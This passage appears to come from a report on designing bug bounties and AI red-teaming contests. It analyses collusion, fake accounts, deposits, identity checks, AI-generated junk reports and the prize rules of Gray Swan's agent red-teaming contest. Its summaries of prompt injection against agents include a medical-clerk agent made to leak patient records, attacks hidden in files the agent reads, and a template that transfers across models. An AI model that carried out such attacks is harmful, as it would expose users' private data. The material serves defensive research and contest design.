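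Waqas (2026) reported in September, in *CrowdStrike Links AI-Generated PhantomRaven Malware to Bug Bounty Hunter*, that the security company CrowdStrike had also linked the PhantomRaven campaign to a bounty hunter and found attempts to compromise companies' systems. It is unclear whether anyone paid a bounty for the results.

The companies' weakness may well have been real, even though the author planted the packages that revealed it. The same situation arises with AI agents, because testers often have to create the hostile web page or message that an agent encounters. A sensible rule would allow this only with the tester's own accounts and data, and refuse payment if strangers were exposed. The organiser should also ask finders whether they or anyone they know helped build the affected system. When a failure appears suddenly, records of who last changed that part of the system may show whether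 that person is connected to the finder.

There seems to be no well-documented case from these two years of a judge or insider colluding with a contestant in an AI contest. That is only weak evidence that such collusion doesn't happen, since it leaves few traces when it succeeds.

### Comparing attacks from different accounts

AI contests have an advantage over most software bounties in detecting collusion. Participants in Gray Swan's arena attack models through its own chat interface, so Gray Swan can compare their attempts as well as their final reports. An honest finder usually fails many times before succeeding, while someone who got the answer from a friend may succeed at once.

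In the spring 2025 contest, only about 3% of attempts succeeded, so an account that repeatedly succeeds on its first try with text resembling another account's is worth investigating. This pattern doesn't prove cheating, because a participant may have developed a method against one model and then used it on the next, and two strangers may have copied the same jailbreak from a public website.

Comparing wording alone catches only careless copying. Code4rena rejects all reports that appear to be direct copies of one another. This discourages sharing, but it also punishes an innocent finder whose report someone stole. Drastic Watermelon warns would-be cheats that judges may notice similar writing styles or reports that arrive seconds apart, and that AI-text detectors may catch them if they use a language model to reword a report. AI-written text is poor evidence of collusion, though, since honest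 people also use language models to write reports.

Drastic Watermelon also mentions a clue that is harder to disguise, namely a group of accounts that always finds the same flaws. But some overlap occurs by chance. Suppose 100 people look for 20 flaws, and each has a 10% chance of finding each one. The chance that any given pair shares at least three findings is only about 1 in 1,000, but there are 4,950 pairs, so about five innocent pairs will look suspicious. Among 2,000 people there would be about 2,000 such pairs. An organiser should therefore treat overlap as a reason to investigate accounts, not to disqualify them, and should give more weight to shared findings that hardly anyone else made.

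### Rewards for reporting cheating

An organiser could pay members of a group to reveal what the logs don't show. Code4rena's code of conduct doesn't mention a reward for reporting. It encourages people who notice a violation to speak to the offender first where possible, and to go to the staff if they need more support. Speaking to the offender first is reasonable for rude behaviour, but it gives a cheat time to delete messages.

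Under the agreement in which Dana reports alone and splits $10,000 equally with Ivo and Ruth, Ivo receives $3,333. If the organiser offers $4,000 and an amnesty to the first member who comes forward with proof, Ivo earns more by exposing the agreement. Dana and Ruth know this, so they have less reason to trust him from the start.

The reward should come out of money that the offenders forfeit, and should be well below the total forfeited. Otherwise friends could profit by staging a conspiracy and having one of them report it. In this example, staging one would cost the three of them $10,000 and earn them only $4,000.

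False accusations are also a risk, especially in contests where removing a rival increases everyone else's share. On Code4rena, a judge who wants to punish someone for bad conduct needs the support of two other judges, except in cases of spam, and staff then review the evidence. An organiser who pays for accusations needs to protect the accused at least as well.

Penalizing duplicate reports doesn't require proof of collusion, but it may discourage honest finders from reporting at all, because they can't know whether someone else has already reported the same failure. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* finds that policies that reduce duplicate reports can leave a company worse off.

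## Making extra identities and junk reports costly

An organiser who doesn't want to cut payments for duplicates can try to make extra accounts too expensive to open. The halving rule works even when accounts are free, but equal splits, recruiting bonuses and prizes for newcomers are safe only if opening another account costs more than it can earn. In 2026 organisers also had to find ways to make worthless reports expensive, because AI tools had made them almost free to write.

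### What another account can earn

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna give a simple example in which everyone who claims a reward R gets an equal share for each account they hold. If Dana holds x accounts, other people hold y, and each account costs c, she keeps

R × x / (x + y) − c × x.

In their example, the reward R is $10,000, each account costs $100 (c), and there are three other accounts (y). Dana keeps $2,400 with one account and $3,800 with two. Each new account adds less than the one before, and her income peaks at about $6,835 with 14 accounts. At that point, each of the other three accounts gets $588, down from $2,500 when Dana had only one.

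The second account raises Dana's share from a quarter to two fifths, which is worth $1,500. If accounts cost more than that, she does best with one. In general, the second account adds

R × y / ((y + 1)(y + 2)).

Dana gains at most a sixth of the reward by adding a second account, and she gains that much only when there are one or two rival accounts. An identity cost of a sixth of the reward is therefore enough to deter her from adding one, however many rivals she has.

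That calculation covers only one finding. Dana can reuse an extra account, just as she could reuse a fake recruiter, so the organiser has to compare the cost of an identity with everything the account might earn before anyone notices it.

A high price for every account also drives honest people away. If accounts cost $1,500, Dana keeps only $1,000 of her honest $2,500 share, and she has to pay before knowing whether she'll find anything. With a 10% chance of success, she wouldn't enter. Ideally, the first account would be free and the second unaffordable. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna note that people would then behave as if false names didn't exist.

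### Whom each rule burdens

Organisers use several kinds of entry rule, and some that work well against junk do nothing about extra accounts.

| Rule | What a second account costs | What another junk report costs | Honest people it burdens most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | The price of borrowing someone's identity | Nothing | People without suitable papers, or who work under a pseudonym |
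| Invitation or track record | The work of building a second record | Damage to the record | Newcomers |
| Minimum payout | Small balances stay locked up | Nothing | Occasional finders |
| Cap on newcomers' reports | Nothing | One of a few places | Newcomers with several findings |
| Refundable deposit | Nothing, if the report is valid | The deposit | People short of cash |
| Working demonstration | Nothing | The work of faking one | Finders of failures that are dangerous to demonstrate |

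### Documents and proof of personhood

Identity checks come closest to the ideal of making a first account easy to open and a second one hard. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* reports that since the third quarter of 2026 the platform has required people to verify their identity before submitting to a paid bounty. Programmes that don't pay for reports remain open to everyone, so someone who can't pass the check can still warn a company.

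Dana can still get a second account despite an identity check by asking Ivo to register and hand over his login. The identity cost is then whatever Ivo charges. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna observe that the price of identities bought from others depends on supply and demand. A large reward in one contest could therefore raise the price, while a check that many poor people can pass might keep it low.

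The organiser can instead ask for identity and tax documents only when someone is due a payment. The many participants who never win anything then don't have to provide them, and the organiser can spot two accounts that name the same taxpayer. MIT's balloon team thought having to provide a social security number had discouraged cheating. But checking at this stage doesn't reduce triage, because someone has already read all the reports.

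*Proof-of-personhood credentials* could let Dana show that she is one real person without revealing which one. An issuer checks each person once, using a government document or a biometric such as an iris scan, and gives them a digital credential. When Dana joins a bounty scheme, her device uses the credential to create a pseudonym and a cryptographic proof that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential. The credential always produces the same pseudonym for that scheme, so she can't join twice. It produces a different pseudonym for each other scheme, so organisers can't use the pseudonyms to match their lists of participants.

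These credentials still carry privacy risks. The issuer has to handle documents or body scans, and nobody can replace an iris if its scan leaks. Within one scheme, the pseudonym permanently links all of Dana's reports, including any she would rather keep separate. She may also lose her anonymity when she wins, since the organiser has to send the money somewhere and may need her tax details. A separate payment company could keep her name from the organiser, but the company would know who she was. She can also still rent Ivo's credential, just as she could borrow his passport.

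### Track records and invitations

A long record of good work is hard to duplicate across accounts. Oyama and colleagues report that Code4rena limits how many reports people can submit based on their "signal", a score based on their past valid reports. Since 2023, Sherlock has withheld payouts from people who have too few valid reports or too low a share of valid reports. Someone who spreads ten findings over five accounts may fall short of the minimum on all five.

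The Node.js programme on HackerOne went further and blocked newcomers who had no signal, so they had to earn a reputation in other programmes first. This would be a poor rule for AI failures, because people with unusual skills may have no record in software security. It might have excluded the lawyer from Melbourne who did so well on Gray Swan's platform.

The software-hosting site GitHub (2026) now combines a public bounty with an invitation-only tier. Newcomers whose signal is too low can submit up to four initial reports to the public bounty. Any one of the four records in the table's last column earns an invitation to the second tier.

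| Severity | Public reward | Invitation-only reward | Findings needed for an invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

A researcher in the upper tier who wants a second account there would have to report some findings at the lower public rates. The cheapest way is to use seven minor findings, which costs her $5,250 in lost rewards. This makes a second identity expensive, while honest newcomers pay nothing up front.

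The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that a critical flaw used to earn at least $20,000 in the public programme. A stranger who finds one now gets half that or less, although the flaw is just as dangerous as one found by a regular.

The two tiers can also encourage hoarding, as OpenAI's loyalty scheme can, but with much more money at stake. A newcomer with one critical flaw and seven minor ones earns $17,000 if she reports the critical one first, and at least $31,750 if she holds it until the minor ones have earned her an invitation. GitHub could prevent this by paying the upper rate for the finding that earns someone an invitation.

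A minimum payout, which withholds earnings until they reach a set sum, is a weaker barrier. In the $10,000 example, a $1,000 minimum would only make Dana cut her 14 accounts to seven, which would still earn her $6,300. A minimum works better for small fixed awards. With a $200 minimum, nobody could use a batch of fake accounts to collect Gray Swan's $100 newcomer prizes, but a real newcomer with one success couldn't collect either.

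### Caps and deposits

Immunefi, a bounty platform for blockchain projects, limits new researchers to one report every 24 hours until they earn their first reward. This spreads reports out but barely restrains a patient cheat. If a grader wrongly accepts 2% of bad reports, someone who submits 30 of them in a month has a 45% chance of getting at least one accepted. HackerOne allows newcomers below a programme's signal threshold at most four submissions, which reduces that chance to 8%. But Dana can get around either cap by opening more accounts, so caps need to be combined with an identity check.

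Bans have the same weakness. Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI* that Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data transfer tool curl, tried banning people who sent him AI-written reports. He found that bans did little good when people could open new accounts the next day. Stenberg had also asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports.

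Caps can delay real findings too. Apple introduced a cap in August 2026, according to *Apple caps bug bounty program due to deluge of AI submissions* (Washenko, 2026). *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) describes it as a cap on open reports and mentions concerns that it would delay credible ones. If each researcher may have only a few reports open at once, someone with more findings has to hoard the rest until the organiser closes an open report.

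Deposits penalize bad reports more directly. Some bounties on Cantina's platform require researchers to pay a deposit before submitting. Cantina gives the example of a $100 deposit, which the researcher gets back if the finding is valid or out of scope but loses if it is low-effort or AI-generated.

The deposit needed to discourage junk depends on how often graders make mistakes. If they wrongly accept a fraction q of bad reports and the reward is R, a bad report loses money on average when the deposit exceeds

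R × q / (1 − q).

For a $10,000 reward and a 2% error rate, this comes to about $204. A $100 deposit would still leave Dana an average profit of $102 per junk report. If a second independent grader reduces the error rate to 0.04%, a deposit of just over $4 is enough. Better checking allows much smaller deposits, which helps honest researchers with little money. The formula applies only if the deposit is kept for every rejected junk report. If some deposits are refunded, the amount must be higher.

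A deposit costs an honest finder little. If there is a 5% chance that the organiser mistakes her report for junk, a $204 deposit costs her about $10 on average. But she may not have $204 to spare, and Oyama and colleagues point out that deposits are harder on people without conventional banking.

Deposits don't discourage Dana from reporting a real failure from several accounts, because she gets the money back each time. Cantina's rule can also lead to disputes, since good researchers use AI too. The platform keeps forfeited deposits, which gives it a small incentive to judge reports harshly. It could remove that incentive by giving the money to charity.

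### Requiring a working demonstration

GitHub has tried to judge reports by their content rather than by how people wrote them. In May 2026 it told researchers to include a working demonstration of the harm an attacker could do. It welcomed AI tools, as long as researchers checked the output. Reports that lead to a small improvement without showing a significant security risk now earn GitHub merchandise instead of cash.

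The organiser has to run the demonstration, because people can use AI to fake the evidence. In May 2025 the curl project received a report through HackerOne with setup instructions and output from a debugging tool. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent far too much time on it before finding that the output was invented and the function it described didn't exist.

Requiring reporters to demonstrate harm can also go too far. Oyama and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which reported leaked private keys and got no reward because triagers wanted proof that the keys could do damage. GitGuardian could have produced that proof only by carrying out an attack. Someone who finds that a model can help make a weapon faces the same problem, and an organiser should never require her to test the instructions.

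A jailbreak is easier to demonstrate, because the organiser can run the submitted prompts on its own copy of the model. The organiser could automate this test and accept only methods that pass, so triagers would never see most of the junk. It would still need to limit free retries, since a finder could otherwise keep submitting until random variation in the model's output let her pass.

### One person with many agents

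Identity checks can limit each person to one account, but with AI agents, one account can now submit far more reports than one person typically would. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* describes how a tool from the company XBOW topped HackerOne's US leaderboard with 285 reported vulnerabilities. Participants in Google's main programme found about two bugs each in two years, so it would have taken roughly 145 of them to report as many, though the bugs may not have been equally serious.

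XBOW's results also show that a large number of reports need not be junk. Its tool confirmed each vulnerability with fixed, non-AI tests because a language model's output isn't reliable evidence of one, according to Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work. An organiser would lose a lot by excluding such a participant.

Participants who skip this checking can profit even when each report is very unlikely to be paid. With two independent graders, a junk report in a $10,000 bounty earns $4 on average. That is too little for ten minutes of Dana's time, but if an agent writes the report for $1, she makes $3 on average. She could submit thousands from one verified account, so checking her passport again wouldn't stop her, but a cap on her reports or a $10 deposit would.

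AI may also increase the number of honest duplicate reports. If ten people use the same model to test the same system, they are likely to find many of the same failures without communicating. Oyama and colleagues cite an earlier study in which duplicates of valid reports rose disproportionately when the COVID-19 pandemic brought more people to a bounty platform. Under the halving rule, ten people who reported the same failure would get about $20 each from a $10,000 reward. If the organiser could have run the same model itself, it might spend the money better by mainly rewarding failures that its own agents had missed.

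### What happened in 2026

curl's bounty was an early casualty. The project had offered between $500 and $10,000 for a flaw, depending on its severity. Stenberg estimated that about one report in six used to be a real vulnerability, but that this had dropped to one in 20 or 30. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, announced that the programme would stop on 31 January. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project concluded that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to invent problems.

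It is hard to tell how much the bounty contributed to the junk reports. On 4 February, Stenberg wrote that early data suggested ending it might make little difference. Three weeks later, *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that the flow of reports had largely dried up. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub when it ended the bounty, which might have confused the people sending junk. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

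The reports then came back, and they were much better. By 11 April, Stenberg was receiving a little over twice as many as in 2025. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15–16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarises another of his posts. In May he was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and called the quality higher than ever, as quoted by Willison (2026). One release in October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

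Ending curl's bounty reduced the number of reports only briefly, and people still reported real flaws without pay. Better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement in report quality, since many other open-source projects saw the same trend. curl is also famous, and finding a flaw in it brings prestige, which an AI company that requires secrecy can't offer.

In March 2026, after what it called a massive surge in AI-generated reports, Google began demanding stronger proof for some reports to its open-source software bounty and stopped paying for certain less important vulnerabilities. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, explains that some reports gave made-up accounts of how to trigger a flaw, while others identified real coding mistakes in places that no attacker could reach.

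This wasn't enough, and from 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in that programme, saying that the vast majority of the automated submissions were invalid. Google still handles reports submitted earlier and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Reports about the software supply chain remain eligible, and some flaws that affect Google Cloud can still go to a separate programme.

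Platforms had trouble as well. Bugcrowd reported that its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks, and in March it announced permanent bans for people who submit low-effort reports in bulk. HackerOne dates the AI-driven volume from February 2026 and calls January part of a "human-only" era. Curl had already received the faked report through HackerOne in May 2025, so that can't be quite right, but the volume may well have jumped that suddenly. In the following months HackerOne tightened signal requirements and used AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates.

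Elastic, a software company whose bounty used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year, says its analysts spend most of their time on reports they eventually close without treating as vulnerabilities. Smaller companies have had to shut down programmes. Splunk mentions that Superthread closed its programme and that Winston AI temporarily closed its public one.

Deposits and identity checks would not have solved the problem that led the Internet Bug Bounty to pause new submissions in the spring of 2026, because good reports also take up maintainers' time. The program, which companies fund to reward people who find flaws in shared software, had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012. HackerOne said that AI was helping people find flaws and that the balance between finding and fixing them had changed, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From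 AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* announced that the project could no longer pay rewards because of the pause.

### When entry rules cost more than they save

Entry rules can also drive away people who would have found real flaws. Oyama and colleagues study this by adding two costs to the model in which researchers and attackers race to find a severe flaw. The first is a participation cost f, for things like preparing a demonstration or risking a deposit, which only researchers bear because attackers don't submit reports. The second is the vendor's cost of triage.

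Researchers join until the expected payoff from searching, after the cost of effort, just equals f. If f rises, some leave. Those who remain have fewer rivals and search harder, but the researchers' total effort still falls. The vendor's cost is

breach damage + bounties + β × n × e,

where n is the number of researchers, e is the effort of each, and β is the triage burden. β combines the cost of handling a report with the number of reports that a unit of effort produces.

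In the main example, there are ten attackers and a 50% chance that a severe flaw exists. A breach costs the vendor 30 units, and an attacker gains 96 from one. The bounty is 20.46, which would be the best choice if triage were free, and the vendor leaves it there. Oyama and colleagues then raise f from 0.1285 to 0.1750, values they chose to shrink the pool from 25.81 researchers to 8.79. (The model allows fractions of a person.)

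Each remaining researcher's effort rises from about 0.36 to 0.42, but total effort falls from 9.25 to 3.68. If the flaw exists, attackers find it first about 81% of the time, up from 58%. The vendor pays less in bounties, but the extra damage exceeds that saving by 1.18 units, so the vendor gains overall only if it saves more than 1.18 units on triage.

| Triage burden β | Vendor's cost before | Vendor's cost after | Change |
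|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

The vendor breaks even when β times the drop in total effort equals 1.18, which gives a threshold of about 0.211. At that threshold, triage makes up about 13% of the vendor's total cost before the change. Below it, the vendor spends less on bounties and triage, but the extra breaches leave it worse off.

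A platform could easily miss this because each remaining researcher's chance of being the first to find the flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. The platform's figures for success and earnings per researcher therefore improve while the vendor's protection gets worse.

Entry rules help a vendor only when its triage burden exceeds a threshold, which is higher for vendors that would lose more in a breach. The threshold is 0.118 if a breach costs 10 units and 0.849 if it costs 100. In the second case, the higher participation cost drives every researcher away, which helps the vendor because triage above that threshold is so expensive that it does better with no working bounty.

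The results also change if the vendor adjusts its bounty. In the main example, a vendor that always chooses the best bounty never gains from a higher participation cost, because it can reduce the number of researchers itself by paying less. With β at 0.2, it responds to the new rules by raising its bounty from 17.34 to 19.67. This keeps 42% of the researchers, but the vendor's total cost still rises from 14.56 to 14.99.

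### How far to trust the threshold

Oyama and colleagues found a positive threshold for all 14 sets of values they tried. The size of the threshold is much less certain, because they took the values from examples in earlier work rather than from data, and nobody has measured β for a real programme. In their main example, attackers win most races. When they lowered the attackers' gain so that attackers won only 5–50% of races, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. A vendor with a β of 0.2 would then benefit from the rules or roughly break even.

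The model's most serious omission is junk reports. It assumes that only skilled researchers submit reports, in proportion to their effort, and that every report costs the same to check. In the model, entry rules can therefore save on triage only by driving skilled researchers away. In practice, the rules may mostly keep out people who would never have found anything, in which case the model undervalues the rules.

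The model also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws. If they mostly look for different ones, losing researchers does less harm. Oyama and colleagues cite data from RAND, a research institute, in which the chance that someone else finds the same flaw was under 1% within 90 days but about 40% over 14 years. An organiser whose AI system will be in use for only a few months may therefore lose less coverage than the model implies.

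A vendor can use a simpler test that doesn't require β. An entry rule has certainly helped if

savings on triage and bounties > damage per breach × drop in valid severe reports.

The right-hand side is the loss in the worst case, in which attackers exploit every flaw that researchers no longer report. For example, if a breach costs $40,000 and the vendor gets three fewer severe reports a year, savings above $120,000 would outweigh even the worst-case loss. With smaller savings, it would remain unclear whether the vendor comes out ahead. Waiting to see whether breaches increase takes much longer than checking for a drop in reports. Oyama and colleagues calculate that, in their example, a vendor would need to observe at least 112 events to detect the rise in breaches, compared with 13 to detect the drop in reports.

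A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could do so much damage that no saving on triage would pass this test. Yet programmes for such jailbreaks have some of the strictest entry rules, because the organiser also has to keep dangerous material away from strangers. A trial environment like the one the Effective Altruism Forum essay suggests could reduce the loss from these rules. Someone who claims to already have a jailbreak could try it there on harmless substitute questions, and if it worked, the organiser would have good reason to consider her for the full programme.

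## A real contest's prize rules, tested and revised

The spring 2025 contest on Gray Swan's platform had unusually detailed public rules, so we can calculate what each prize would pay someone who cheated unnoticed. The calculation tests the rules and doesn't imply that any contestant cheated. The rules already banned second accounts and sharing attacks.

The contest's main sponsor was the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Contestants attacked anonymous AI agents in simulated jobs. One agent, for example, was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the target was to make it reveal another patient's data. Each success was a "break", and a person could score only one break for each combination of model and target. New targets appeared in four weekly waves. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists these prizes:

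| Prize line | Total | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked leaderboards | $86,000 | Top 40 in waves 1 and 2, top 60 in wave 3, top 100 overall |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | Everyone, in proportion to their breaks |
| First-break bounties | $25,800 | First person to achieve all of a wave's targets on a model, $300 each |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | The 20 people who find the most harmless requests that a model refuses, $500 each |
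| Newcomers | $5,000 | First 50 new users to score a break, $100 each |

### The shared pools

The contest had three pools of $15,000 each, one for waves 1 and 2 together and one for each later wave. In Gray Swan's example, a pool has 3,000 breaks worth $5 each, so someone with 100 breaks earns $500. Suppose Dana has 100 breaks and repeats them all from a second account. Because breaks count once per user, the pool now has 3,100 breaks. Dana's 200 are worth about $968, and the extra $468 comes from the other contestants.

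Dana would probably have gained less in the actual contest. Only the first 15,000 breaks in each of the three pools counted, or 45,000 in all. Gray Swan's (2025) published totals for each model add up to about 62,100, so at least one pool must have filled up. In a full pool each counted break is worth $1, so Dana's repeats would earn at most $100. Contestants whose breaks came too late to count would lose out.

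Contestants also had to write and submit every attack by hand. If each repeat takes three minutes, 100 repeats take five hours and earn about $94 an hour in the small pool or $20 in a full one.

Collusion pays more than a second account, because friends can swap breaks as well as copy them. Suppose Dana, Ivo and Ruth have each scored 300 breaks, with no overlap between them. If they share everything, each has 900. In full pools, their combined income rises from $900 to as much as $2,700, although the organiser learns nothing new.

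The limit of 15,000 encourages people to submit early, but it could also encourage them to wait. If the first pool fills up on a Thursday, further breaks earn nothing from it. The rules don't specify whether a wave's targets still count after the next wave opens. If they do, a contestant has a reason to hold her breaks until Saturday, when the new pool starts.

### Leaderboards and first breaks

The top five contestants all finished with 924 breaks, so speed decided their order. Since 924 is 44 targets times 21 models, they had probably broken every target on every model. The winner's overall prize was $2,000, and places six to ten earned $500 each.

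If one of the five had repeated everything from a second account, slightly more slowly, that account would have come sixth. It would have earned $500, plus about $860 if it also won an average prize on each of the three weekly boards. Everyone below it would have moved down a place, and the last prizewinner on each board would have lost their prize.

The swap between Dana, Ivo and Ruth works here too. With 900 breaks each, they would have taken seventh, eighth and ninth place, ahead of the person who actually came seventh with 899.

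Prizes for overall rank made up a small part of what the best contestants earned. Across all prize categories, the fourth-placed contestant earned $9,262, more than the winner's $7,332. The top ten earned $53,712, or 31% of the prize money. Gray Swan paid 161 people in all.

The first-break bounties resist fake identities best, because each model has only one prize per wave and a second account adds nothing. They also discourage hoarding by rewarding speed. But they are open to collusion. Suppose a wave has nine targets, and on some model Dana has achieved five and Ivo the other four. Neither qualifies alone, but if they swap solutions, one of them can claim the $300 and share it, possibly ahead of someone who was about to finish all nine unaided. A group that did this on all 22 models would collect $6,600 in one wave.

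### Newcomers and harmless requests

The $100 newcomer prize rewards people for opening new accounts. Gray Swan paid only people who had earned at least $100 in total, and this prize alone meets that minimum. A new account can therefore collect $100 after one break, and ten such accounts can collect $1,000.

The rules excluded users who had scored breaks in earlier competitions, but an experienced contestant could get around this by registering with a new e-mail address. The main protection was that nearly 2,000 participants were competing for only 50 places, so a cheat had to act quickly to get one.

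The payout minimum wouldn't have stopped other small frauds for good either, because smaller balances carried over to later competitions.

Contestants could also use fake accounts to profit from the over-refusal prizes. The rules required each contestant's examples to be meaningfully distinct from one another, but not from other people's. If Dana's list is long enough for the top 20, she can submit it again from a second account and win another $500, or she could give it to Ivo to submit.

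### Saving a method for a later contest

The weekly waves gave contestants little reason to hoard a method of attack. A bounty that pays only the first reporter would pay Dana once for a jailbreak. In this contest, she could use the same method on each week's new targets, and her breaks remained valid even if a rival also found the method.

When the contest ended, the sponsoring AI companies received the full set of attacks and could start fixing the weaknesses they exposed. A contestant with a good method therefore had to choose between using it in that contest and saving it for the next one.

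Saving a method for a later contest would have been a poor bet here. Gray Swan's next contest, in May 2025, offered $20,000, and a later one, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), offered $40,000. A larger prize pool, $300,000, came only after 80 weeks. If expected winnings grew in proportion to the pool, saving a method that long would have been worthwhile only if the weekly risk of losing it was below about 0.7%.

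### How many findings were there?

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the contest's 1.8 million attempts across 44 scenarios, each with its own target. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and contestants broke every model repeatedly. According to Gray Swan, success rates ranged from 1.5% of chats for a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.5% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks hidden in material the agent read, such as a log file, succeeded nearly five times as often as attacks typed directly into the chat.

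Those 62,000 breaks came from far fewer separate weaknesses, because many attacks worked on more than one model. According to Zou's talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* (2025), 15–50% of attacks transferred from one model to another. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

Some attacks also worked on many targets with hardly any change. Zou and colleagues describe one template in which the attacker only had to change the harmful request. It worked on 58% of the 44 targets on one Google model, 50% and 45% on two others, and 33% on each of two models from other developers. That is about 96 breaks from one template, more than a tenth of what the top contestants scored.

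The $40,000 contest produced a similar pattern. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues found five such groups, and in four of them one person had contributed every attack.

They also reran a sample of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44–81% of the time on each of the others. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Breaking a robust model therefore often reveals a weakness in other models too, which usually makes it worth more to the organiser. The 2025 rules counted breaks on robust and weaker models equally in the pools and on the leaderboards.

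An organiser who pays for every combination of person, model and target may thus pay dozens of times for one weakness. But it's hard to say how many findings the organiser should pay for. The figure of 8,648 leaves out only exact copies, so an attack counted again if a single character changed. Dziemian and colleagues used AI models to sort all the attempts by strategy and got nearly 1,000 groups, which they then reduced to 27 broad strategies. An organiser could defend paying for 27 findings, 1,000, or some number in between.

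Some evidence suggests that extra copies of an attack are worth little to a developer. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools. One produced 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other produced 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks. In the worst case, the model trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks, and the one trained on the smaller collection failed on 11.

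The test was small, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the three other set-ups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks that worked. They give their own tool an extra reward whenever it succeeds with a technique it hasn't found before. A contest could pay people the same way.

Repeated breaks are still useful because sponsors also wanted to know which models were harder to attack, and that comparison requires many attempts by many people on the same targets. The organisers of the 2025 contest also built a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks.

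### The 2026 relaunch

Gray Swan relaunched its platform on 20 October 2026 with a contest it calls its largest yet. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided the $300,000 in prizes. The contest dealt only with instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, and new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November.

The 2025 rules banned automated tools and required contestants to write every attack themselves. The new rules require a human participant to operate each AI agent being tested. Anyone caught ignoring an agent that does things it shouldn't is barred from that contest and future ones.

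This looks mainly like a safety rule, but it also slows down cheating. If Dana could leave agents running unattended, repeating 100 breaks from a second account might take her a few minutes of work instead of five hours. Requiring a person to be present means she still has to spend some of that time. It doesn't stop her from opening the second account, and a ban from future contests does little to deter someone who can return under another name.

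Other changes could make people value their original account more. The new platform offers training certificates, and its best performers can be invited to do paid testing. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, a series of weekly challenges, also lets contestants build a public record. Someone who splits their successes between two accounts has a weaker record on each.

The attacks now take more technical skill, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to do this work. With fewer serious competitors, a colluding group of a given size would make up a larger share of them. If Gray Swan used the extra money simply to scale up its 2025 prizes to a total of $300,000, the gains from cheating would rise by about 75%, while a new account would cost no more than before.

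### New rules for $170,000

Suppose an organiser wants to repeat the 2025 contest on a budget of $170,000. With 44 targets and 22 models, there are 968 combinations. The organiser could pay for the first break of each combination and separately for each new method of attack.

| Prize line | Price | Maximum number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First break of a target on one of the 11 easier models | $25 | 484 | $12,100 |
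| First break of a target on one of the 11 harder models | $75 | 484 | $36,300 |
| New method, reported during the contest | $1,600 | 50 | $80,000 |
| New method, reported in the following 12 months | $1,600 | 10 | $16,000 |
| Harmless request that a model refuses | $20 | 500 | $10,000 |
| Supervised session for a newcomer | $300 | 12 | $3,600 |
| Second judge and identity checks | – | – | $12,000 |
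| **Total** | | | **$170,000** |

**First breaks.** The organiser tests the models beforehand to decide which are harder to break. Microsoft's Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge set a precedent by giving more points for harder levels. An attack counts only if it works in at least half of 40 automatic reruns. Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks failed when retried on the same model, so some breaks in a contest without reruns are luck.

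**New methods.** A method counts as one finding however many targets it works on. Two judges must independently agree that it differs from every method already reported. The first reporter gets half of the $1,600. The other half follows the halving rule, so each reporter's share of it halves with every additional report.

**Refused requests.** Each distinct request earns $20 once, for the first person to report it. Submitting somebody else's list earns nothing.

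The organiser pays 12 newcomers $300 each to attend a live session with an experienced tester, instead of paying $100 for a new account with one break. Dana can't attend under two names without someone recognising her.

Anyone can enter with an e-mail address, but they must pass an identity check before claiming a new method or collecting money. Each person may claim at most ten new methods, and a registered team counts as one person.

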